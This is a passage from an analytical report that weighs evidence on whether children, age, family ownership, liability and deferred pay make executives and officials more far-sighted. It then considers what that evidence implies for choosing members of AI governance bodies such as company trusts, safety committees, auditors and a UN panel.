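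To check the result, they looked separately at the sex of the first child, which doesn't depend on when couples stop having children. They also looked at companies that changed chief executive, which removes lasting differences between companies, and found an effect of similar size. The effect also remained when they matched executives with the same political preferences.

The estimates had been larger in the first draft, which Posner (2015) summarised. The draft's sample size comes from the NZ Herald.

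| | First draft, 2015 | Published version, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 379 | 416 |
| Higher rating with a daughter | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Extra spending on social responsibility, as a share of net income | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| Size compared with the effect of a female chief executive | About a third | About a quarter |

The rating gap shrank by nearly a quarter while the sample grew by only a tenth. The 37 additional executives could have caused this on their own only if those with daughters scored about 20% lower than the rest. Cronqvist and Yu probably changed other parts of the analysis too, so the estimate depends on choices of method.

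The comparison group is also small. The executives had 2.6 children on average, so if boys and girls are equally likely, only about 70 to 90 of the 416 had no daughter. A few unusually irresponsible companies run by executives with only sons could account for much of the gap.

The spending figures are even less convincing. CEIBS's *CEOs with daughters make kinder, gentler bosses?* puts the extra spending at $59.5 million a year. KLD records companies' strengths and weaknesses, not their spending, so Cronqvist and Yu presumably converted its ratings into dollars. It is hard to believe a company would give up a tenth of its profit because its boss has a daughter.

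### What the ratings leave out

KLD rates companies on community, diversity, employee relations, the environment, human rights and products. The link between having a daughter and a higher rating was strongest for diversity. According to The Conversation's *Company chiefs with daughters make for kinder workplaces*, the diversity rating covers things such as child care, flexible hours and how a firm treats women and minorities. Having a daughter could easily teach a father to care about these without making him think more about disasters.

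A good rating is also weak evidence that a firm manages rare dangers well. A drug company might offer excellent child care and recycle its waste while studying a lethal virus in a badly sealed laboratory. Until the virus escaped, a rater working from public information would have little reason to mark the company down. Similarly, an AI company could earn high marks for treating its workers well and using clean electricity even if it could not control its most capable model.

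Ratings are not very reliable even on ordinary matters. In *Family Firms and Carbon Emissions*, Borsuk, Eugster and colleagues cite research by Berg and colleagues showing that several agencies' ratings are inconsistent, and that a rater's general opinion of a company affects its environmental score. An executive who is good at public relations could therefore raise the rating without making anything safer.

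### Daughters, emissions and financial risk

Greenhouse gas emissions are a better measure because they are physical quantities and cause harm over a long period. Homroy (2023), in *GHG emissions and firm performance*, studied companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, from 2007 to 2017. Average emissions fell by 10% after a company appointed a chief executive with a daughter. These companies were also more likely to set emission targets and make climate part of their business strategy.

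Homroy compares each company with itself over time, so the estimate comes entirely from changes of chief executive. Companies were becoming greener throughout this period, so emissions would tend to be lower under a later chief executive than an earlier one, whatever his family. Homroy adjusts for each year and finds similar effects in the first and second halves of the period. But boards often choose a new chief executive because they want a new strategy. If having daughters had already made some candidates greener, a board that wanted greener policies would be more likely to pick them. Daughters would then have affected who got the job, and the company might have cut its emissions anyway.

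Homroy mainly wanted to find out whether lower emissions raise profits, and the 10% figure was the first step. The method assumes that an executive's daughter affects profits only through emissions. Cronqvist and Yu's results count against this assumption, because they also link daughters to diversity and employee relations, either of which could affect profits. This problem doesn't undermine the 10% figure itself.

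Homroy found that daughters had no effect on chief executives' risk aversion or investment decisions. By contrast, *Do CEOs Who Are Raising Daughters Reduce Company Risk-taking?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese study of non-state companies between 2000 and 2019, found that those led by people with daughters took fewer risks than those led by people with only sons, and were less prone to overinvestment and financial crises.

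A child's sex was much less random in China than in Britain during these years, because some couples used abortion to avoid having a girl. Parents with only sons may therefore have differed from parents of daughters before their children were born. Feng and colleagues found the largest differences among chief executives born in strongly patriarchal regions, where couples were probably most likely to choose sons. But daughters could also have a larger real effect there, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

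Neither study could show the effect of a stake in the future, since fathers of sons have one too.

### What fatherhood does to pay

To measure the effect of a personal stake in the future, researchers need to compare executives before and after they have a child of either sex. Dahl, Dezső and Ross made this comparison with Danish official registers in *Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 2012). The conference version covers 10,655 private companies with at least ten employees from 1996 to 2006, when 1,383 male chief executives had 1,592 children.

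Dahl and colleagues tracked each employee's pay under the same boss. After the boss had a child, his employees earned about 0.2%, or roughly $100 a year, less than they otherwise would have, while his own pay rose by 4.9%. At the average company, with 86 employees, the staff together lost about $8,600 a year and the boss gained about $6,200.

The two sums are similar, but one didn't necessarily come out of the other. New fathers may work harder, and men may have children when they expect a pay rise. The boss's pay rose by 6.3% after the birth of a son and 3.5% after the birth of a daughter. Timing is a weaker explanation for that difference, since nobody could plan the child's sex.

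The effect on employees depended on birth order as well as sex.

| The chief executive's new child | Pay of female employees | Pay of male employees |
|---|---|---|
| First child, a son | +0.8% | −0.5% |
| First child, a daughter | +1.1% | +0.6% |
| Later son | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| Later daughter | −0.1% (not significant) | −0.2% |

Dahl and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that fathers want more for their families, that a first daughter makes them more generous to everyone, and that a first child of either sex makes them think better of women. Three influences can fit almost any four results, and the researchers didn't begin with formal predictions.

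An earlier paper by Ross and others emphasized daughters rather than fatherhood. Columbia Business School reported that daughters narrowed the gender pay gap at their fathers' companies, while sons had no effect. In the table, however, a first-born son narrows the gap by 1.3 percentage points and a first-born daughter by only 0.5.

If the loss to employees is real, fatherhood led these men to favor their own families at other people's expense. This resembles how members of Congress protected their sons from the draft, though the sums here are tiny.

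### Larger families and larger companies

A company that grows quickly is harder to manage without its current boss, so an executive who fears losing his job has a reason to expand it. Liao, Nguyen and Pawlina (2022), in *Family to Firm Expansion*, a working paper, suggest that this reason is stronger for executives with more children. In their model, shareholders keep the boss unless profits fall below a certain level, and replacing him costs

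c × I

where I is the amount the company has invested and c is a fixed fraction. More investment makes him more expensive to replace. The harm he suffers if they dismiss him is

m × eⁿ

where n is his number of children and m sets the scale. Each child multiplies the harm by e, about 2.7, so a father of three suffers 20 times as much as a childless man. The assumption is extremely steep, but the model mainly needs the harm to rise with each child.

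The model predicts that executives with more children will invest more, put less effort into choosing investments and avoid anything that makes profits volatile. Liao and colleagues tested this on S&P 500 companies from 1998 to 2018. Each additional child raised the yearly chance of a large capital investment by 1.1 percentage points, from typically about 9%, and the chance of a merger or acquisition by 1.7 points, from about 34%. Executives with more children had steadier earnings at their companies, but investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. The link between children and investment was weaker at companies with better governance.

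Executives choose how many children to have, and confident people may both have large families and buy other companies. Liao and colleagues tried to deal with this partly by looking at changes of chief executive, but boards choose executives who suit the company's plans, so a company about to expand may hire a different sort of person.

If the finding is right, a bigger family makes an executive more careful to keep his job. That caution may also protect the public, for example when a scandal would get him dismissed. But a firm with steady earnings can still have a small chance of disaster, just as an insurer can report regular profits for years before a flood ruins it. An executive afraid of dismissal might also expand a dangerous project because shareholders want growth.

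### Younger chief executives and emissions

Age affects both how long executives will live with the results of a decision and how long they must keep impressing employers. In *CEO age and corporate environmental policies* (2024), Le, Nguyen and Gregoriou tried to explain why companies with younger chief executives pollute less. They used the US government's records of greenhouse gas emissions from plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, and collected the chief executives' ages by hand. Their sample has 12,512 yearly observations of plants belonging to 1,074 companies, from 2010 to 2022.

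Plants emitted less when their company had a younger chief executive. These companies spent more on reducing emissions, ran their plants more efficiently and burned cleaner fuel. Le and colleagues propose that younger people grew up knowing more about climate change, which would be a cohort effect, and that they have longer careers to protect, which would be an age effect.

Their test of the career explanation relies on non-compete agreements, which prevent executives from leaving to work for a rival. When these agreements became easier to enforce, an executive's prospects depended more on success in the current job. Emissions then fell further under younger executives than under older ones. The legal change did not affect anyone's life expectancy, so career concerns probably explain at least part of the age difference. Ambition seems to have had a better effect here than among Italian mayors,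 who raised spending before elections, but it helps the climate only while employers reward executives for cutting emissions.

Boards know a candidate's age and may choose younger bosses for companies that are already modernising. Le and colleagues compared similar companies and tried other statistical corrections, but these methods are weaker than researchers' use of close elections to study mayors, since luck can decide who wins those. The background evidence is also less settled than Le and colleagues suggest. They cite the same 2014 study by Borghesi and colleagues once for the claim that younger bosses are less likely to invest in social responsibility, and once for the claim that younger bosses have more incentive to do so.

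Younger bosses also seem bolder. Le and colleagues cite Serfling's finding that chief executives take fewer risks as they get older, and that younger ones spend more on research and development. They also cite Hossain and colleagues, who found that companies with risk-averse bosses have higher emissions. Replacing a reliable coal boiler with a new technology is risky for a company, so a bolder boss can make the company cleaner. A bolder boss at a technology company could also release a product before anyone understands its dangers.

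### Companies that pass from parents to children

Owners who expect to leave a company to their children have a stake in it that outlasts them. If that stake makes them far-sighted, family-controlled companies should take better care of the future than companies with thousands of small shareholders.

Executives' children and ages appear at first to change what firms do. Borsuk and colleagues compared 6,610 listed non-financial companies between 2010 and 2019 and found that family firms emitted less than other firms, directly and through their suppliers and energy use. The difference appeared mainly after countries adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015. Yet family firms made fewer public commitments to cut emissions and had lower environmental ratings. Borsuk and colleagues think family firms do more than they advertise and are less inclined to greenwash.

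Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions*, dispute the first half of that account. They say about two-thirds of the earlier study's observations were estimates by a data provider, because few companies published their emissions at the time. Only 18% of the larger firms in the 35 countries they studied did so in 2010. If the dirtiest family firms did not report their emissions and the provider gave them typical figures for their industry, family firms would look cleaner than they were.

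By 2023 and 2024 more than 80% of such firms reported their emissions, so Dyck and colleagues used actual figures for 3,769 companies in those years. Family-controlled firms had slightly higher emissions than firms without a controlling owner. To see whether owners' values mattered, Dyck and colleagues had an AI language model search public information for signs that the families cared about the environment, such as donations to green causes and support for climate policies. Compared with firms without a controlling owner, family firms emitted about 25% more if the family showed little concern and about the same if it showed a lot.

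The owners' concern made more difference where cutting emissions was cheap. In those cases, firms owned by concerned families emitted 10% to 24% less than firms without a controlling owner. Where cutting emissions was expensive, family firms emitted about 20% to 50% more, regardless of how concerned the family was.

Given these results, the weak public commitments that Borsuk and colleagues found may have reflected weak effort. But the two studies cover different companies. The lower emissions that Borsuk and colleagues found were concentrated in North America and in three industries, whereas Dyck and colleagues leave out the United States. Borsuk and colleagues also got similar results when they used only reported emissions, although Dyck and colleagues point out that this sample was much smaller and about half American. Family firms could emit less than other firms in America and more elsewhere.

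Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to children, because family ownership affects companies in other ways too. A controlling family can ignore shareholders who want quick profits, but it can also take out money that the company might have spent on cleaner machinery. It usually has most of its wealth in one business, so it has reason to fear new regulations whether or not it has heirs. Ownership rarely changes, so Borsuk and colleagues couldn't compare the same company with and without a family in charge.

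In one attempt to get round the problem, they used the chief executive's tenure to predict family ownership, assuming that tenure itself doesn't affect emissions. That assumption is doubtful, because they also found lower emissions in family firms whose board members had served longer.

A family that owns a firm also has a larger stake in the company than in the climate. Its heirs inherit the whole firm but share the atmosphere with everyone, and one company's emissions hardly affect the climate. A family planning for its grandchildren could reasonably protect the firm's reputation and finances and leave the climate to governments.

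### How far to trust the findings

Researchers can find effects by chance in these studies because they have many possible tests to choose from. They can ask whether an executive has any daughters, how many, whether the first child was a girl, or whether most were girls. They can also choose among outcomes such as ratings, emissions, pay, hiring and acquisitions. With four ways to describe the family and ten outcomes, there are 40 possible tests. About two would look significant at the 5% level by chance, and those are the most likely to be published.

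*The daughter effect* (Dasgupta, Ha and colleagues, 2018) found that chief executives with daughters were more likely to appoint women to their boards, but it covered only companies in the S&P 100. Many positive results of this kind come from the same few hundred prominent Americans, whose families researchers identified by hand, so the results support one another less than they appear to. A similar finding about daughters in Congress disappeared when researchers looked at other years, and researchers have put few of the studies of large companies through a comparable test.

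The Danish research is more trustworthy because it uses official registers that record every birth, rather than newspapers and web searches, to identify families. Its results are smaller and concern pay and hiring. Of the claims about large companies, the link between daughters and diversity is the most believable because it has an obvious explanation and resembles the Danish results.

### A stake or a change of mind

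Of these studies, Ronchi and Smith's *Daddy's Girl* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of a stake from that of socialisation. They studied Danish workplaces from 1992 to 2017 that had a single manager and employed 12 or 13 people on average. Among male managers who had a child while in the job, they compared those who had a first daughter with those who had the same number of children but only sons.

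After managers had a first daughter, women's relative earnings rose by 4.4% and their share of the workforce rose by 2.9% (about one percentage point). That is roughly one more woman for every eight workplaces. The managers hired women in place of men with similar education, hours and pay, and the change had no clear effect on sales or productivity.

The change began right after the birth and lasted at least eight years. A newborn daughter won't look for work for about two decades, and a man who employs a dozen people can't do much about the job market she will enter. Ronchi and Smith therefore conclude that the managers' attitudes changed, and contrast them with the legislators whose opposition to the draft faded once their sons were safe.

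Part of that argument is weaker than it looks, because the legislators responded to the danger even though one vote rarely decided anything. People may therefore act on a stake even when they can hardly affect the outcome. Ronchi and Smith also found a larger effect among managers with daughters in their late teens or older than among those with younger daughters. They attribute this to what fathers learn as their daughters grow up, but a father whose daughter is about to start work also has more to gain from fair employers.

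An earlier study of company founders found no effect when a daughter was born. Jönköping University's *Daughters make companies more gender-equal* (2023) reports that the effect became important when the founders' daughters started school, which fits learning better than a sudden change of attitude. Ronchi and Smith reply that the study had only about 100 births, and that when it looked at daughters' ages, it compared fathers of young girls with much older fathers of boys. Their own sample is far larger, so the immediate effect they found is probably real in Denmark.

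Both studies cover only how companies treat women, so they can't show whether a father would work harder to prevent a disaster. The research on fatherhood and family size is closer to that question, and the executives in it seem to have looked after their own pay and jobs.

Pollution could provide a more direct test. An executive whose children live near one of the company's chemical plants has a stake in that plant that he doesn't have in the others. Researchers could compare toxic releases from the plants before and after the children move away, as the draft study compared votes before and after a son passed the age limit. If releases from the nearby plant rose again after the children left, the executive had been protecting his own children, but if they stayed low, he had probably learned to care about the neighbours.

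## What this implies for who sits on AI governance bodies

An executive could move his children away from a chemical plant, but not from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. That is a possible reason to appoint parents, or people young enough to live with the results, to the bodies that oversee AI. How much this would achieve depends on who chooses the members now and how far one member can change a decision.

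### Who decides and who advises

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five seats, four filled in October 2026 | The sitting trustees, in consultation with the company | Elect most of the company's directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Four in November 2025, with a new appointment in 2026 | Members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation | Halt the release of a model |
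| External auditors at six AI companies | Due by 31 December 2026 | The company that each auditor will check | Audit, with no fixed date for finishing |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Publish assessments, without making rules |

Anthropic created its trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. According to Anthropic, trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time. They serve one-year terms. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in October, four of which the trust could fill. One of the four was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three by other shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

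The trust's independence is limited because Anthropic designed it so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, the co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though not on the trust's directors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees.

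OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation controls its business. Fortune (2025) described a committee of four, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to stop releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, reports Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had delayed some releases. In 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and been one of Anthropic's first trustees.

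The plan to use auditors comes from a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to name their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Officials from a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, negotiated the dates.

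Governments also employ specialists to test models. Christiano advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. These specialists are technical staff, so they are less like committee members than the other people discussed here.

The UN panel has the most open selection process. It drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says three UN bodies reviewed the applicants before he proposed the final list. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026, in a vote recorded at the request of the United States (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

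### Ages and youth seats

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance as selection criteria. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. It has no age criterion and no youth seat. The United Nations reports that the members are 19 women and 21 men, but publishes no breakdown by age. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise describe their appointees by experience.

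Some ages are public anyway. The UN panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, are 62 and 63. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve who became an Anthropic trustee in July 2026, is 72. US securities rules require public companies to disclose their directors' ages, but the rules don't clearly cover people who only elect directors.

When the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's trust in October, he said that "as a grandfather" he wanted to help make AI benefit humanity in the long term (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He may well mean it, but the British study of new grandparents found almost no rise in their worry about climate change, so his being a grandfather is weak evidence of how he will vote. His scientific record, which includes helping to overturn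 the accepted view of the universe's expansion, is probably a better guide to whether he will disagree with his colleagues.

### What each view would recommend

If a personal stake makes decision-makers take catastrophic risk more seriously, appointers should look for people whose families would share the danger. By the earlier formula, a 72-year-old with two children has the same stake in an event 25 years away as a childless 40-year-old, so appointers shouldn't choose on age alone. They should also make sure that members can't protect their own families without reducing the danger to everyone else. For example, they shouldn't promise early vaccine doses to the families of people who oversee research on engineered viruses.

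Those who think that party and incentives matter more would ignore families and look at who pays and reappoints the members. They would worry most about the auditors, because each company will hire its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others check their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. No study of parenthood in this field has shown nearly as large an effect on a decision about public safety.

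The same people might dislike the one-year terms at Anthropic, since a trustee who wants to stay needs colleagues' support every year. A single long term would remove that pressure. In Besley's model, however, an official with no next term doesn't risk losing reappointment by following a private interest, so a single long term is safest for members who have no shares to protect.

Bostrom's argument about short remaining lives has a less obvious implication. On his person-affecting view, the best launch date depends on how long everyone now alive has left, and a committee much older than the population would pick a date that suits itself. In the earlier example, risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left would wait about nine years. A 62-year-old has about 22 years left, which gives

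p = (1/22 − 1/1,400) / (1/22 + 0.105) = 0.30

and a wait of about five years. A committee of 62-year-olds acting only for themselves would therefore launch four years too early for the average person. A committee of 30-year-olds would wait two years too long, at the expense of people who are already old. So this view recommends a spread of ages close to the public's, with no preference for youth.

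### How far one member can change a vote

Suppose nine people vote on a risky proposal, such as releasing a model that its testers don't fully understand, and each backs it with probability 50%. It needs five votes, so it passes half the time. Now replace one member with a similar person who has a family stake, and suppose the stake makes that person 9 points less likely to vote yes, the middle of the range for legislators with draft-age sons. The vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. Eight people can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of these are even splits. The fall in the chance of a majority is

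0.09 × 70/256 = 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points.

| Members with a family stake (41% likely to vote yes) | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One | 47.5% |
| Three | 43% |
| Five | 38% |
| All nine | 29% |

No appointment rule could produce the large change in the bottom row, because most candidates already have children. In the draft study, 87% of the legislators whose families could be traced were parents. At that rate, a nine-member committee would have about one childless member on average, and a parents-only rule would replace just that person.

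A drop of 2.5 points could still be worthwhile. If the proposal carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, the one replacement lowers that chance by about one in 4,000, saving two million lives on average. But the committee might also turn down a model that would have saved more people than it endangered.

This calculation assumes that members vote independently and are evenly balanced. If each of the other eight had an 80% chance of backing the proposal, they would split four to four less than 5% of the time, and the replacement would lower the chance of approval by only 0.4 points. But members talk to one another. If the new member of an evenly balanced body also made each colleague 3 points less likely to vote yes, the chance of approval would fall by about 9 points, to 41%. The young Bavarian councillors seem to have had most of their influence through their colleagues' votes.

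Votes may also have unequal weight. On the six-person Anthropic board of October 2026, with the chief executive breaking ties, the chief executive's vote would decide the outcome 62.5% of the time if everyone else tossed a coin. Any other director's vote would decide it 25% of the time. A 9-point shift in the chief executive's chance of voting yes would therefore change the chance of a yes outcome by 5.6 points, against 2.3 for the same shift in another director. Anyone concerned about personal stakes should look first at the person in charge, which fits Growiec and Prettner's expectation that a few leaders will make the decision.

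The 9-point effect is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from votes on a near and undisputed danger to a son. Childless members and parents may differ by much less on AI, or parents may even be more favorable to it, as they are in polls about AI in general. If the true effect were 1 point, one replacement would lower the chance of approval by about 0.3 points.

### Age limits, family tests and privacy

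Choosing members by age is legally awkward but has precedents. US law bars employers from favouring younger workers over those aged 40 or more, though outside directors and trustees may not count as employees. In 1991 the Supreme Court let Missouri keep requiring its judges to retire at 70, and the US Constitution sets minimum ages for Congress and the presidency. An age range for a public AI committee would resemble these rules. It would still exclude some excellent people, and the evidence that a 45-year-old would decide more wisely than a 70-year-old is weak.

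A test of parenthood is much harder to defend. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six adults experience infertility at some point, and others choose not to have children for reasons including concern for the world. The test would probably also fall more heavily on women, whom interviewers already question more about their families. Andrea Leadsom's remark about motherhood shows how such a claim can sound to people without children. Her rival Theresa May had spoken publicly about being unable to have children. Leadsom apologised and left the contest within days.

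Any serious test would also be intrusive. Someone would have to decide whether to count stepchildren, an estranged son or a pregnancy. Measuring how long a candidate expects to live would require medical records, and some people at risk of Huntington disease don't want to know their own life expectancy. Publishing the names of officials' children could expose them to threats. Candidates can volunteer the information, as Stubbs did, but once some do, others may feel they have to explain why they haven't.

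The draft votes are another reason for doubt, since legislators with draft-age sons seem to have been protecting their own sons. A parent with the same motive on an AI committee might take little interest in a model that helps foreign hackers attack a power grid.

### A stake can also be a conflict of interest

Appointers usually try to exclude people with a personal stake. Candidates for the UN panel must disclose "financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence". Ukraine raised a concern of this kind about one of the 40 people chosen, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Read literally, the disclosure rule would also require candidates to report that they have children.

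US federal ethics law handles this sensibly. Officials may not take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse or a child under 18. The restriction doesn't cover broad policies that affect a large and diverse group of people. An official may therefore work on a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe even though her minor daughter would benefit from it. She would have to stay out of a decision about one chipmaker if her daughter owned its shares.

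Only private stakes are a problem, but some stakes are hard to classify as private or shared. A member whose child has an incurable disease might want powerful AI years sooner than other parents do, and a member in her eighties might want it sooner for her own sake. Neither is corrupt, and barring them would be cruel, but their colleagues should know that the choice between an early and a late launch affects them unusually strongly.

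Exclusion also has drawbacks. In his government post, Christiano will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is proper, but the government loses a leading specialist's help on the work he is known for.

Removing a financial interest probably reduces bias more than adding a family one. In the earlier example, having two children only halved the executive's bias of 1,000, but giving up the shares would bring it close to 1. This is an argument for appointing trustees who own no equity, though the executives they oversee still own a lot of it.

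### Commissioners and committees for the future

Some governments have given an office the job of representing future people, whatever the holder's age or family. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to take account of people's long-term needs, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises those bodies. The commissioner can review a body's conduct and recommend changes. The body can reject a recommendation if it has a good reason, but must publish its response.

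The best-known test came in 2019, when the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector had recommended it, and the future generations commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed it. Drakeford cited the cost and said he also put more weight on the environmental damage than the inspector had. Howe may have helped change his mind, but he might have refused to spend the money anyway.

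Elsewhere the law has had less force. Also in 2019, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, finding its duties too general and aspirational to enforce in that way. Wales's Auditor General reported in 2020 that public bodies were starting to plan differently, though unevenly. The size of the effect is unknown because we can't observe how public bodies would have planned without a commissioner.

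Finland's Committee for the Future, set up in 1993, consists of 17 members of parliament from all the main parties. It responds to the government's report on the long term, which comes out once in each parliament, and rarely handles bills. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a Longer Time Horizon*, judged its influence to be mostly indirect, through debate and the ideas members take to other committees. For AI, this influence might matter more than it sounds, since many legislators have never had to think about a disaster that hasn't yet happened.

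Offices with stronger powers have not lasted long. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations that could comment on bills and ask for time to do so, but let it lapse after its first commissioner's term. Hungary appointed a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate complaints, then reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman in 2012. Legislators who find such an office inconvenient can abolish it. Anthropic's trustees face a similar threat from a supermajority of shareholders.

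### Youth seats and people who stand in for the future

A committee can easily reserve a seat for a young person. Uganda reserves five seats in its parliament for youth representatives, but there seems to be little good evidence on how reserved seats affect policy. The closest evidence comes from the Bavarian councils, where extra young members shifted a little spending to child care. But those councillors won ordinary elections, and colleagues may be less willing to listen to someone in a token seat.

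The case for youth seats also assumes that young people think further ahead, which the studies of mayors only partly support. Alternatively, a governance body could ask any member to represent people who aren't born yet. Kamijo and colleagues (2017) tested this approach in *Negotiating with the Future*. Small groups in a laboratory chose between a larger payment for themselves and a smaller one that left more for the groups after them. When one member was told to speak for the later groups, 60% of groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

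That difference is much larger than any found in studies of real parents, and assigning the role requires no questions about anyone's family. But the participants were playing for small sums, with no employer or party to answer to. Most people can be generous to strangers for an afternoon, but a director might not keep it up for three years while a rival company was about to release a better product. An AI committee could easily test the idea by giving the role to a different member at each meeting and recording whether its decisions changed.

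### Liability and deferred pay

Liability gives decision-makers a stake by contract or by law, and the best evidence on its effects also concerns families. In nineteenth-century New England, a woman's property generally passed to her husband's control when she married, so a banker's creditors could reach it. New laws then protected wives' property in later marriages. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks whose managers had married before and after the change. Managers who married after it had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more heavily and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife was richer than her husband.

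Putting a household's money at risk made bankers more careful, regardless of how much they loved their children. This works less well for the worst disasters, because an AI company that caused a trillion dollars of damage couldn't pay, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a partial remedy, in which courts could award extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. No court record yet shows whether that would change what companies do.

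Deferred pay gives decision-makers a personal stake in later outcomes. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses. Evidence from that crisis suggests that the kind of pay matters. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives had interests more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better, and perhaps worse. Executives who hold shares profit when a gamble succeeds. Pensions and deferred pay, by contrast, may be lost if the bank fails. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives held more of their wealth in this form before the crisis had a lower risk of default during it. The pay didn't necessarily cause the lower risk, since banks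 that were already cautious may have paid people differently.

Age becomes a problem again when the dangers are decades away, because a 72-year-old has about an 8% chance of living to collect a bonus due in 25 years. If her heirs could collect it, and she gave each of two children half the weight she gives herself, a $1 million bonus would be worth about $530,000 to her, before any discount for the wait. A company can write such a bonus into an older executive's contract to give her a reason to care about 2051. An executive without children could name a niece or a charity.

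Deferred pay can make an early launch less profitable. If directors received nothing until a model had run safely for ten years, they would have less to gain by beating a rival to market by a month. Deferral would not add to their fear of extinction, since neither they nor their heirs would be alive to use the money.

### Publishing the reasons later

Committee members might also take more care if they knew people would later read what they had said. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides a natural experiment. In 1993 its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after the change.

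Members, particularly the less experienced ones, came to meetings better prepared and cited more data. They also became more inclined to conform and less inclined to argue. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit probably outweighed the harm, because newer members' remarks had more influence on later discussion.

Bernanke spent eight years as chair under that rule, and anyone can now read what he said during the 2008 crisis. AI companies publish much less. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's committee had delayed releases because its chair had to testify in court, and the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust isn't public. Either company could record each member's vote and reasons, along with an estimate of the risk, and release them after a fixed time with dangerous technical details removed.

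Releasing members' estimates and votes after one or two years would let the next committee see whose estimates had been wrong. Five years may be too long for a technology that changes in months. The records would also provide evidence this report lacks, because after a few dozen votes researchers could check whether members' ages were related to their choices, without asking about their children.
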